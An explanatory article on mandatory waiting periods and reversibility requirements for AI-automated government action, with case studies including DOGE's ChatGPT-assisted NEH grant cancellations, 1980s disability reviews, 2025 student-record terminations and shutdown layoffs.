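# Mandatory waiting periods and reversibility requirements for AI-automated government action

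## What waiting periods and reversibility requirements are meant to do

A waiting period, or cooling-off period, is a required delay between a government's decision, or its notice of that decision, and when the action takes effect. Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost the government can undo an action's effects on the person affected and on itself. For example, a law might require an agency to wait a set number of days before dismissing staff, or forbid it to delete records it could archive instead. The wait gives a court or another reviewer time to step in before anyone is harmed, and a reversibility requirement limits the damage if the reviewer steps in too late.

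Waiting periods and reversibility requirements matter more if software does the government's work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) says that US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence and class 445 of them as "high-impact". The fear is that such systems could carry out thousands of dismissals, payments or grant cancellations before a judge has read the first complaint.

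### How courts review executive action

The Congressional Research Service's *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government* (2020) describes the usual course of such a suit. The people affected must first learn of the action, from a letter, a published rule or sometimes only a payment that doesn't arrive. They then file a complaint in a district court, the lowest federal court. The complaint must show that the court has jurisdiction, make a plausible case that the government broke the law, and ask for a remedy. The government answers or moves to dismiss. If the case survives, the two sides exchange evidence and the judge rules, either on the undisputed facts or after a trial. The loser generally has 60 days to appeal and, after the appeal is decided, 90 days to petition the Supreme Court, which accepts about 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 petitions it receives each year.

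All this takes time. According to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026), the median civil case took 6.9 months from filing to disposition in the year to June 2026, and the median for cases that reached trial was 33.7 months from filing to trial. For appeals, the U.S. Courts' *Table B-4* (2025) gives a median of 9.9 months from notice to final order in the year to September 2025. These figures cover all kinds of cases, and suits over an urgent federal policy often move much faster.

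Courts can act quickly through interim relief, a court order that holds matters in place until the judge decides the case. *Temporary Blocks* (Goldberg, 2025) describes the two common forms. A temporary restraining order lasts up to 14 days, unless the parties agree to more or the court finds good cause to extend it, and a judge can issue one without hearing the other side. A preliminary injunction can last for months or years, and the government must have a chance to argue against it. To win an injunction, the challengers must show that they will probably win the case and will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favors them, and that an injunction serves the public interest.

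Courts grant such orders sparingly. They normally wait for the evidence and decide on a remedy at the end, and if money could repair the harm later, that is ordinarily a reason to wait. Filing a suit does not pause the agency's action. Under section 705 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, an agency may postpone its own action while a court reviews it, and the court may order a postponement to prevent irreparable injury, but neither is automatic. Review also comes late because section 704 generally limits it to final agency action, so a challenger usually cannot sue over a draft or a plan. But if an agency's rules require people to appeal to a superior official before they go to court, section 704 requires the agency to suspend the action in the meantime.

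A quick order may still protect only a few people. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025) the Supreme Court held that a federal court may not block a policy for everyone when a narrower order would give complete relief to the parties who sued. The agency can then keep processing everyone else. The ruling has not ended broad injunctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) followed 34 nationwide injunctions issued in the five months before the decision and found 14 still in force a year later, along with 16 new ones. The Court also left open class actions and the section 705 stay, which is in effect a waiting period that a judge imposes case by case. A stay delays the effective date of the action itself, whereas an injunction forbids officials to enforce it, as an analysis in Just Security explains.

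The review gap is the time between a government action taking effect and the first order from a court or other reviewer that can halt it. It varies widely. President Trump signed an order restricting birthright citizenship on January 20, 2025. A court in Washington State issued a restraining order two days after several states asked for one, before the policy had taken effect, so there was no gap. The Supreme Court's final ruling, in a separate suit, struck the order down on June 30, 2026, about 17 months after it was signed (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision*).

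In an older dispute, by contrast, most power plants were already complying with the Environmental Protection Agency's mercury limits, or were well on their way, by the time the Supreme Court ruled against the agency in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), as a senior agency official pointed out afterwards. When the agency issued its greenhouse gas rule later that year, The Dispatch recounts, opponents cited the episode and asked the courts to freeze the new rule at the outset. The litigation over mercury was slow enough for this to happen without AI. *The Administrative Procedure Act's Stay Provision*, an essay on section 705, observes that a program is also harder for a court to set aside at the end of a case if the agency has already partly or fully carried it out.

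### Advising, selecting and executing

An automated government action is an official act that affects rights, money, jobs or records and is selected or executed wholly or largely by software. The software can be simple. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, covers both programs that follow fixed "if A, then B" instructions and AI that learns patterns from data. The narrower term "AI agent" means an AI system that operates software to carry out multi-step tasks, rather than only giving advice. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) similarly describes agents as systems that create content and also operate autonomously to accomplish complex tasks.

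Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, divides the government's use of AI into collecting data, analyzing it and executing decisions. A slightly different division, based on how close the software comes to performing the legal act, is more useful for deciding when review should happen.

When software advises an official, such as by summarizing a file or drafting a letter, the official still reads the file and decides. The work moves at the official's pace, though bad advice can lead the official to make more wrong decisions.

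Software can also select the cases. Rozenshtein imagines a homeland security system that identifies every visa overstay and generates an enforcement action for each. Officers still carry out the actions, but they no longer have to search for cases, which used to take most of the time. How much protection the officers provide depends on whether they examine each case or only approve it.

Software can also execute the act by stopping the payment, closing the account or changing the record. Britain's Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, shows that this requires no AI. A fixed formula calculates the monthly award for millions of claimants from the wages they received in each assessment period. Some claimants were paid on a different day when their payday fell on a weekend or holiday, so two months' wages landed in one period and their benefit dropped sharply. Sales recounts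 that the Court of Appeal held the arrangement irrational in 2020. Unlike a careless clerk, whose mistakes are scattered, the formula made the same mistake for everyone with that pattern of pay.

### A simple model of harm before a halt

Four quantities determine how much lasting harm an unlawful or mistaken program does before a reviewer stops it:

H = r × t × w × u

H is the number of people permanently harmed before the halt, r is the number of cases the agency processes per day, t is the number of days until the halt, w is the share of decisions that are wrong, and u is the share of those wrong decisions that nobody can undo.

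Suppose an agency uses software to stop benefit payments. It processes 1,000 cases a day, and a court halts the program 20 days after the affected people learn of it. One decision in ten is wrong. A late payment can fully compensate most of the people wrongly cut off, but a quarter of them lose something money can't restore, such as a home. By the time the court acts, the agency has handled 20,000 cases, made 2,000 wrong decisions, and permanently harmed 500 people. In this invented example, a waiting period is meant to reduce the number of people cut off before the court acts, and a reversibility requirement is meant to reduce the share of wrong decisions that cause permanent harm.

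| Brake | Cases per day | Days until a halt | Share wrong | Share that cannot be undone | People permanently harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 10% | 25% | 500 |
| Rate limit | 200 | 20 | 10% | 25% | 100 |
| 15-day waiting period | 1,000 | 5 | 10% | 25% | 125 |
| Check before each decision | 1,000 | 20 | 4% | 25% | 200 |
| Reversible design | 1,000 | 20 | 10% | 5% | 100 |

A staged rollout also reduces the first term, because the agency starts with a small share of cases and expands only if the action passes checks. If the agency handles 100 cases a day for ten days and then goes to full speed, it processes 11,000 cases before the halt and permanently harms 275 people. If the check on the tenth day catches the problem and the agency stops, it permanently harms 25. Because the four terms multiply, modest reductions in each have a large combined effect. Halving all four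 cuts the harm to a sixteenth, or about 31 people.

The waiting period helps only if the affected people receive notice when it begins. If they find out on the day their payments stop, the 20 days start only then, and the wait does not protect them.

An agency cannot process more cases than it has, so r × t also has a ceiling. This changes the results a good deal when software is fast. Suppose there are only 5,000 cases. At 1,000 a day, the agency finishes in five days, and the court's order on day 20 comes too late to stop any of them. Halving the speed does not help, because the agency still finishes by day ten; the rate has to fall below 250 cases a day before anyone benefits. The 15-day waiting period does not help either, because the agency can process all the cases in the remaining five days. A 20-day wait would prevent all of the harm. When software can complete an action in hours,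 a waiting period shorter than the time a court needs prevents very little harm.

The share of wrong decisions, w, depends on what counts as wrong. In the example, the agency has the power to stop payments but sometimes picks the wrong person. If it has no such power, every decision is unlawful, so w is 100 percent and the number of people permanently harmed rises from 500 to 5,000. Only a check on the agency's legal authority, not more accurate software, would reduce that number.

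The terms also affect one another. A missed payment is easy to correct in the first week and much harder after an eviction, so the share of the harm that nobody can undo tends to grow the longer the error lasts. Reversibility can also delay a court order, because interim relief depends on irreparable harm, and a government that can show it will be able to restore everything later has a good argument against an immediate halt. That may be a fair trade if restoration is quick and complete, but a reversibility requirement could leave people worse off if restoration is mostly theoretical.

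### The worry about speed and the doubts about delay

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) state the worry most clearly. They argue that AI systems' speed and coordination might erode courts' ability to stop lawless action in time, leaving injured people with after-the-fact remedies that are hard to win against the federal government and may be wholly inadequate. They add that AI systems will by default be built to obey, whereas human subordinates sometimes resist unlawful orders. Their argument rests on what such systems can do rather than on past cases in which AI acted before a court could stop it, and how much AI speeds up government beyond older bulk processing is an empirical question. They ask when the friction of human decision-making is essential to liberty and how to balance it thoughtfully against efficiency, but they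 do not propose a general waiting period.

Others doubt that more procedure is the answer. Bagley (2019) argued in *The Procedure Fetish*, before the present wave of AI, that procedural rules do less for legitimacy and accountability than lawyers assume and can worsen the problems they are meant to fix. Caputo also criticizes accumulated procedure, noting that changing one number in an air quality standard took three years and 700,000 public comments, and would rather have courts defer to agencies that properly audit their AI. Mechanick (2026), in *The false choice between creating abundance and constraining autocracy*, thinks there is too much procedure for building projects and too little for presidential action and discretionary spending, where the Supreme Court has narrowed judicial review.

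Mechanick also points out that courts can act quickly. One took less than a month to block the Trump administration's attempt to stop a nearly finished offshore wind farm, and courts rejected five further attempts against other wind projects within six weeks. But each case involved a single, conspicuous order against a large project, and construction could resume once the order was blocked. At the pace of the benefits example, a month is long enough for 30,000 decisions. Closing the gaps in judicial review, as Mechanick proposes, would let more people get to court, but it would not by itself make courts rule sooner.

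## Whether AI makes government act faster than earlier bulk processing

A US president has to work through nearly three million employees, and Rozenshtein argues that this has limited presidents more than the Constitution has. Civil servants can carry out an order slowly, misread it or never hear of it. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein's lecture describes five ways AI could remove that limit. AI-driven attacks would justify more use of emergency powers. Automated surveillance would let the government enforce every law against everyone. Automated messaging would drown out critics. Secret military systems would act before anyone could oversee them. And a model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo in the government against the president's preferences.

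Speed matters most in the military example. Software at Cyber Command detects a foreign intrusion into the power grid at 3:47 a.m., chooses a counterattack and disables foreign military networks within about three minutes. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, and congressional leaders hear about it from CNN later that day. The domestic argument is more about control. If software does the work, nobody can stall, and the time that used to pass between an order and its execution disappears. O'Keefe and colleagues add that AI systems will not leak to the press by default and can act online without revealing that they belong to the government. Both points matter for court review, because people can't sue over an action they don't know about or can't trace to an agency.

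O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that AI has yet to transform the executive branch, and they expect government to keep lagging behind private companies in adopting it. AI would widen the review gap only if it shortened the time an agency needs to act and that time had been protecting people. A year of private preparation doesn't protect the people affected if the action takes effect on the day they hear of it.

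### How two officials canceled 1,400 grants

The best-documented case is the cancellation of grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives, museums and documentaries. The details are public because people who lost grants sued and, after a dispute over the government's records, obtained thousands of internal documents.

Awarding these grants is slow. Each year, NEH recruits more than 1,000 outside experts to sit on over 200 panels, which review more than 5,500 applications. A national council then makes recommendations, and the chair decides (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). Cancellations were rare. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the ruling that decided the case, reports that Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades at the agency,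 could remember only a couple.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "gender ideology" and environmental justice. A February order gave them 30 days to review all their grants. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the connection of every award made since January 2021 to these subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A" (none).

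On March 12, 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the agency's leaders. Both worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office Trump had created in January. Neither had experience with government or humanities grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chair, Michael McDonald, a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants" that listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million still unpaid.

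The staff had rated 1,162 grants "N/A", according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), which the grantees' side filed in the case. Fox then submitted the short description of each to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required the answer to begin with yes or no and give a reason, all in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT would interpret the term. Neither official read the grant applications.

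Some of ChatGPT's answers were absurd. It linked DEI to a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and to a project that used advanced imaging to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses. Fox combined the answers with the staff's ratings in a spreadsheet that marked 1,057 grants as DEI. Where staff had seen no connection, the "DEI Rationale" column contained ChatGPT's sentence word for word.

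The ChatGPT step took at most 19 days, from March 13, when Wolfson sent the staff ratings, to April 1, when McDonald was already objecting to the rationales. The work itself probably took far less. If submitting a description and saving the answer took a minute, all 1,162 would have taken about 19 hours. Reading the same descriptions at two minutes each would have taken about 39 hours, or two to three working days if Fox and Cavanaugh split them. On these rough figures, ChatGPT saved about 20 hours of work, or little more than one working day for each of them.

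ChatGPT also had little effect on how many grants survived, since sorting the grants by award date would have produced almost the same cancellation list. About 400 other grants from the Biden years had no DEI mark from staff or ChatGPT. The American Council of Learned Societies says the two officials presumed that these were wasteful too and listed them for cancellation unless they fitted the new administration's aims. DOGE's final cancellation lists held about 1,477 grants. About 40 awards from the Biden years survived, many of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

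McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox then obtained administrator access to a Microsoft email account outside the agency's own system and used it to send the notices with McDonald's typed signature. Late on the day most of the notices went out, Fox reported that 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organizations had gone through. Between April 1 and 3, three weeks after the first meeting, more than 1,400 grantees learned that their funding had ended, effective immediately.

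### The review gap in the grants case

Most of the notices took effect on or about April 2, 2025. Counting from that date, the case ran as follows.

| Date | Event | Days since April 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| May 1, 2025 | Scholarly associations file the first of the two suits | 29 |
| June 9, 2025 | A court in California restores grants to a few organizations | 68 |
| July 25, 2025 | Interim relief covers the whole proposed class of grantees | 114 |
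| May 7, 2026 | Final judgment for the grantees | 400 |
| July 6, 2026 | The government appeals | 460 |
| August 5, 2026 | The court reserves part of the money for possible legal fees | 490 |

For most grantees, the review gap was 114 days. The first month passed before anyone in this case sued. The associations asked for a preliminary injunction in mid-May, and the judge, Colleen McMahon, scheduled written arguments through June 20. A week later the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. CASA*, and McMahon reopened the arguments to ask whether an order could still protect all 1,400 grantees. She concluded that it could, because the order would cover only a defined group bringing a class action.

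That delay did not depend on how quickly DOGE had chosen the grants. If Fox and Cavanaugh had spent three months reading full applications, the grantees would still have found out on the day their funding ended, and the court would still have needed 114 days. But if the notices had taken effect 30 days later, the delay would have been about 84 days.

McMahon's July order suspended the terminations and barred the agency from committing the funds elsewhere, but it did not require the agency to pay the grantees on schedule. McMahon held that only the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government, could order that. The grantees therefore went without funding for most of the next year, and McMahon wrote in May 2026 that the terminations were still in effect.

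By then, the period that several grants were meant to pay for had passed. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who teaches English at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 award for a book about a temple theft. Her grant year, from May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026, ended before the final judgment. Valerie Orlando's stipend for summer research was due in June 2025, before even the interim order. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship at a historical society that depended on NEH money. Some grants had required their holders to take leave from teaching. In July 2025, the court found that grantees had looked for new jobs and faced indefinite delays to their books.

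The agency's own losses are harder to trace. According to the complaint, its staff heard on April 1, 2025 that DOGE wanted to cut staffing by 70 to 80 percent. The plaintiffs also challenged the staff cuts and program closures, but McMahon dismissed those claims in July 2025, partly because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The court's protection of the grant money therefore did not extend to the staff who would have to administer it.

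The final judgment went further than the interim order. McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment by punishing viewpoints, discriminated by race, sex and other protected traits, and were made by DOGE officials who had no legal power to make them. She ordered the government to rescind the notices but did not order immediate payment. *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that by June 30 NEH was offering to reinstate grants. The government appealed a week later.

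In late May the grantees' lawyers asked the court to hold back 15 percent of the payments to cover any fees it later awarded them. McMahon set aside 2.5 percent in August, partly because money held back could not be spent on humanities work, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The appeal was pending in late August. In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about University of California grants that two agencies had moved to cancel, also over DEI, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*.

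### Bulk action without AI

Government has cut off benefits to large numbers of people using much older tools than AI. In 1980 Congress told the Social Security Administration to check regularly whether people receiving disability benefits were still disabled. The Reagan administration began the checks in March 1981, months before the law required them. Over the next three years state agencies reviewed about 1.2 million cases, and nearly half a million people lost their benefits. More than 200,000 of them got their benefits back on appeal.

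That is roughly 430 terminations a day for three years, close to the NEH rate of about 470 a day for three days. Thousands of state examiners did the work, mostly from paper files. They also applied some unlawful rules uniformly, much as software would. In *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld relief for people with severe mental illness who had lost or been refused benefits under an unpublished policy that presumed many of them could work.

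Relief came slowly. In early 1983 Congress let people keep their benefits while they appealed. Federal courts ordered changes in some states, and other states stopped terminating benefits on their own. The administration suspended the reviews in April 1984, about three years after they began. That October Congress passed a law that generally required the agency to have evidence of medical improvement before ending someone's benefits.

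The foreign student cases of 2025 were much faster. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) keeps an electronic record for each foreign student in the United States, and students may lose the right to study or work if the agency terminates their record. In spring 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ran the names of about 1.3 million students through an FBI database of police records. An official told a federal court that 10 to 20 employees did this in two to three weeks. The search produced about 6,400 matches, some of them for minor offenses or dropped charges, and ICE terminated more than 4,700 records.

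Students began to win restraining orders in early to mid-April, some within about a week of losing their records. Dozens of orders followed. On April 25, about a month after the terminations began in earnest, the government told the courts it would restore the records. In May a federal judge in California barred the government nationwide from arresting students or terminating their records again on the same basis.

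| | Disability reviews, 1981–84 | Student records, 2025 | Humanities grants, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | Nearly 500,000 people | More than 4,700 records | More than 1,400 grants |
| Who selected them | Thousands of state examiners | 10 to 20 employees | Two DOGE officials, using earlier staff ratings |
| Tools | Mostly paper files | Database name check | Spreadsheets, keyword search and ChatGPT |
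| Time to carry out | About three years | Weeks | Three weeks |
| Reversal | Over 200,000 restored on appeal; reviews suspended after three years | Government began restoring records after about a month | Interim order after 114 days; judgment after 400 |

The student case weakens the claim that government needs AI to act faster than courts can respond. A name check screened a thousand times as many people as ChatGPT did at NEH, in about the same number of weeks. Students still got help sooner than the grantees because they faced an immediate risk of arrest or removal, which judges treat as urgent, and because the agency could restore a record without anyone ordering a payment. Automated programs such as Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud also did great damage before generative AI.

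### What AI added

Databases could already list everyone who met a condition, and mass email could notify them all within hours. ChatGPT added the ability to sort grants by what their descriptions meant. Fox's keyword search caught only descriptions that contained the chosen words, and no sensible keyword for DEI would have caught the plastics project. An official can ask a language model a vague question about any text and get an answer, and can therefore pursue a policy that nobody has defined well enough to put into a database query.

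The drawback is a kind of error that is hard to foresee. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT gave the officials reasons to cancel because it had inferred from their repeated questions that they wanted them. Nobody tested this, and a simpler explanation is the wording of the questions, since almost anything in the humanities might relate "at all" to diversity.

ChatGPT also wrote the reasons for cancelling grants. Before language models, an official who wanted to cancel 1,000 grants could either give them all the same reason or find people to write 1,000 separate ones. Fox's spreadsheet had a separate sentence for each grant that ChatGPT marked, so it looked as if someone had considered them one by one. McDonald did not know where the sentences came from, but he objected to some of them before all the notices had gone out and later told the court that several made no sense. The grantees never received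 these reasons, because the notices all used nearly the same standard text. A better model or a more careful prompt could produce reasons that an acting chair or a judge would find much harder to dismiss.

The number of people involved may matter more than either of these. The agency's staff had reviewed the 1,162 grants and found no connection to the banned subjects. Fox got a different answer from ChatGPT, so no one had to persuade the staff to change theirs. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about this loss of human resistance. But resistance was ineffective in this case, because McDonald did object and DOGE overruled him within a day or two.

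AI could save far more time where each case requires long reading, as in the disability reviews. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing video, in which 20 people using AI do work that once took 2,000. If a hundredfold saving applied to disability files, the examiners of 1981 could have finished their three-year review in under two weeks. The saving might be much smaller for medical files than for drone footage, but the example suggests that AI would speed up government most in programs where the law now demands individual attention, and least in those where a name or a date is enough to decide the case.

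### How far agencies let agents act

In the NEH cancellation, Fox put the question to ChatGPT, moved the answers into a spreadsheet and sent the emails. No AI agent was involved. An agent could in principle do all of this from one instruction, which might reduce a few days' work to an hour.

Federal use of AI has grown quickly, but the available figures reveal little about how often software carries out an official act. The 3,611 uses in the latest federal inventory range from transcription tools to systems that affect people's benefits. The Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at selected agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before. A single entry may be a chatbot that a few employees try out or a system that handles thousands of cases a day, so growth in the total doesn't show how much authority agencies have handed to software.

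The known deployments mostly leave the final step to a person. In December 2025 the Food and Drug Administration offered all its staff optional AI agents for work such as managing meetings and reviewing product applications. At about the same time, the Internal Revenue Service began introducing agents from the software company Salesforce, which said they would not make final decisions or pay out money. Since January 2026 Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, has run a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which contractors use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment.

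Software does act alone in cybersecurity. Rozenshtein notes that autonomous systems at the federal cybersecurity agency block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year. No human could approve each one, and a mistaken block is usually easy to undo. DOGE came closer to affecting individual rights when it used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation, though sorting replies is much less consequential than dismissing the people who wrote them.

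So the fear that agents will complete thousands of legal acts before a court can respond is still mainly a forecast, though not a remote one. In the Medicare pilot, for example, a program rule requires the clinician's review, and the government could relax that rule without any advance in technology.

### Will and authority

A skeptic could conclude from all three cases that the speed of government depends on how badly officials want something and whether anyone has the power to stop them. The disability reviews began early because the administration chose to start them then. The student terminations needed only a database that the FBI had run for decades. At NEH, Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved fast to keep government employees from "dragging their feet on cancellations". On March 31 Fox told McDonald that they were getting "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later admitted that the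 White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to save time. An agency head who believed he had the final say could have stopped the cancellations whether or not anyone used ChatGPT.

Legal authority mattered even more, because McMahon ruled that DOGE had no power to cancel these grants at all, so more careful selection would not have made the cancellations lawful. This reading fits the NEH evidence better than the claim that AI let the government act too fast for the courts. ChatGPT saved perhaps a few days of reading, a small part of the 114 days the court took to issue an order protecting the whole class.

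But the skeptic's argument treats will and labor as separate, and the disability reviews show that the need for labor can limit what a willing administration can do. The Reagan administration wanted to continue its reviews, but it needed state employees to carry them out. By early 1984, roughly half the states had stopped terminating benefits or were under court orders that restricted terminations. Some governors had told their agencies not to comply, which they could do because the thousands of examiners who did the work were on state payrolls. An administration that could run the same reviews on its own software would not have needed the governors' cooperation.

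## Which automated government actions can be undone

When the court ruled for the humanities grantees in May 2026, the agency could still change their awards from "terminated" to "active" in its database, and Judge McMahon could order it to withdraw the cancellation notices. But nothing could restore the year Elizabeth Kadetsky had planned to spend on her book.

Technical reversal means restoring a record, account or payment to its earlier state. Legal reversal means that someone with the authority, such as a judge, an agency head or Congress, orders officials to undo the action. Practical reversal means that the affected person ends up where they would have been if the government had not acted.

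Technical, legal and practical reversal all get harder with time, but at different rates. Technical reversal often becomes impossible suddenly, when a bank's deadline passes or an agency overwrites its backups. Legal reversal gets harder over months or years, as filing deadlines expire and judges become reluctant to disturb arrangements people have since made. Practical reversal usually starts to get harder within days, when rent falls due or a patient misses treatment. An agency that calls its system reversible because the software can restore old records has therefore shown very little about what happens to people. This distinction matters for rules such as Canada's directive on automated decisions, which grades systems partly by how reversible their effects are.

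### Payments

Most federal payments travel through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that moves money between bank accounts in batches. According to *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), a guide from Nacha, the organization that writes the network's rules, a sender can reverse a payment only within five banking days of settlement and only for specific errors, such as a duplicate. The receiving bank has no duty to process a reversal, and it can return one if the account no longer holds enough money. An agency whose software paid 10,000 people twice might therefore recover only part of the money, even if it noticed the mistake the next morning.

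If an agency concludes a month after making a payment that the recipient was never eligible, it generally has to collect the money as a debt. It has more power over benefits that reached an account after the owner's death or legal incapacity. The US Treasury's *Green Book*, a guide to federal ACH payments, describes how the government recovers these through a procedure called reclamation. Federal regulations in the eCFR require the agency to begin reclamation within 120 days of the date it knew or should have known of the death. It generally cannot reclaim payments more than six years old.

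Overpayments made during a recipient's lifetime are a separate debt, and the government often fails to collect them. The inspector general of the Social Security Administration (SSA) identified 17,979 adults who died between December 2022 and December 2024 still owing a total of about $240 million, or roughly $13,300 each. In 59 of 125 randomly sampled cases, staff had not followed the agency's recovery policy, including 40 in which they never tried to collect from the estate. As the title of SSA OIG's *SSA Has Opportunities to Potentially Recover an Estimated $106 Million in Overpayments* (2026) suggests, much of that money was legally recoverable, but the agency had not pursued it.

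Wrongly withheld money seems easier to put right, because no five-day limit applies and the agency can pay late as long as the law still lets it spend the funds. But the recipient can be harmed in the meantime. An Atlanta woman recovering from congestive heart failure lost her benefits and ran up tens of thousands of dollars in medical bills after Social Security mistakenly recorded her as dead, according to WSOC-TV's *Woman loses benefits after Social Security mistakenly declares her dead* (2026). Restoring her benefits would not by itself cancel the bills.

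When the government pays someone by mistake, it may lose the money and the cost of trying to recover it, but it can spread that loss across all taxpayers. When it wrongly withholds a payment, the loss falls on a single household, which may have no savings to absorb it.

### Personnel

An agency can reactivate an employee's email account and building pass within a day. It can withdraw a layoff notice almost as quickly, as the Department of Health and Human Services did during the government shutdown of October 2025.

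On October 10 HHS sent layoff notices to about 1,760 employees, although it had meant to send only 982. The department's personnel chief, Thomas Nagy, blamed "data discrepancies and processing errors" for the other 778, according to the Washington Examiner's *HHS said 'data discrepancies and processing errors' led to RIF* (2025). Staff started withdrawing the mistaken notices the same day. On October 20 Nagy told a federal court that 954 notices remained in effect after further withdrawals (*Declaration of Thomas J. Nagy Jr*, 2025).

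The mistake did limited damage because the notices had not yet taken effect. Even the employees HHS had meant to lay off would keep their jobs for another 60 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health Department Accidentally Laid Off Nearly 800 Workers* (2025), which also gave the courts time to act. On October 15, five days after the notices went out, Judge Susan Illston issued a restraining order covering workplaces with members of the unions that had sued. On October 28 she issued an injunction that paused the notice period for the shutdown layoffs. At least 4,100 employees across the government had received shutdown notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HHS Gives Details of Shutdown-Related Cuts in Court Filing*.

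The notice period was less useful to the employees. In the *PI Order*, the October injunction from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Illston cited human resources staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who came back over a weekend to prepare layoff notices and were then told to issue notices to themselves. Employees who wanted advice about health insurance or retirement had few people left to ask.

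Once people had left, reversal took much longer. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, dismissed about 200 employees around October 6, and the Small Business Administration dismissed 73 on October 29. Both agencies had issued the layoff notices before the shutdown. On November 12 Congress ended the shutdown with a law that denied any "force or effect" to layoffs carried out during it and required agencies to reinstate the employees with back pay. The Small Business Administration wrote to its 73 former employees on November 17 to withdraw their layoffs, but wrote again the next day to say that the layoffs stood.

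On December 17, about ten weeks after the first of these dismissals, Illston ordered both agencies to reinstate the employees. Her ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Enjoining Reductions in Force* (2025), describes harm that back pay could not repair. One former employee had paperwork showing health coverage until December 2, but a doctor said it had lapsed on November 1. Others went without treatment for themselves or their babies.

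Illston refused to postpone reinstatement until the end of the case, partly because of the outcome of another suit. In that suit, Judge William Alsup ruled in favor of probationary employees whom the government had wrongfully dismissed, but he would not order their reinstatement because "too much water has now passed under the bridge" and they had found new jobs.

In January 2026 Illston decided that some State Department layoff notices could stand because they predated both her injunction and the act of Congress, though she called it "a very close call", according to Bloomberg Government's *State Department Layoff Notices Can Remain in Effect, Judge Says* (2026). The unions and the government settled in September 2026. Agencies must remove layoffs from their shutdown plans and give 30 days' notice before changing the plans to allow them again, according to SEIU's *Unions Win Withdrawal of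 Shutdown Mass Firing Orders* (2026), a statement from one of the unions. The notice period gives the unions time to go back to court before agencies try again.

A team can lose many of its members during a long layoff even if they keep their pay, as happened at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). At the end of March 2025, HHS told nearly all the staff of NIOSH's laboratory in Spokane, Washington, that it was dismissing them. It later placed them on paid leave, and it brought them back on January 13, 2026. By then about a quarter of the mining safety division had retired or taken other jobs, and about half of another division had gone, including its director and deputy director, according to union stewards' estimates in The Spokesman-Review's *After 9 months of uncertainty, federal workplace safety agency NIOSH brings back* (2026). Across NIOSH, 233 people,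 or 22 percent of the staff, left within a year (ISHN, *Wonderful news 600 NIOSH employees are reinstated*, 2026), though some would have left anyway.

Jerry Poplin, a senior scientist at the Spokane laboratory, waited six months before taking a university post. He told The Spokesman-Review that nobody had maintained important equipment, that outside partners had lost trust in the government, and that some research would be "completely lost". Supervisors told one steward that they could not freely hire replacements. The government had reversed the layoffs technically and legally, but this did not restore the laboratory to its earlier condition.

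### Data

An agency can usually restore an altered or deleted record from a backup or a log of earlier values. This becomes harder as staff make legitimate changes to the same records, because restoring an older copy would erase those changes too. Careful software design can solve much of that problem, but it cannot retrieve a copy that someone outside the agency already holds.

Social Security's Death Master File is a good example. The agency shares it with other agencies and outside organizations, which use it to match records and prevent fraud. In April 2025 the acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, directed staff to add living immigrants whom the Department of Homeland Security had reported. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, SSA OIG (2025) put their number at 6,231. The Trump administration did this to pressure them to leave the country, according to a New York Times report cited in the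 Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*.

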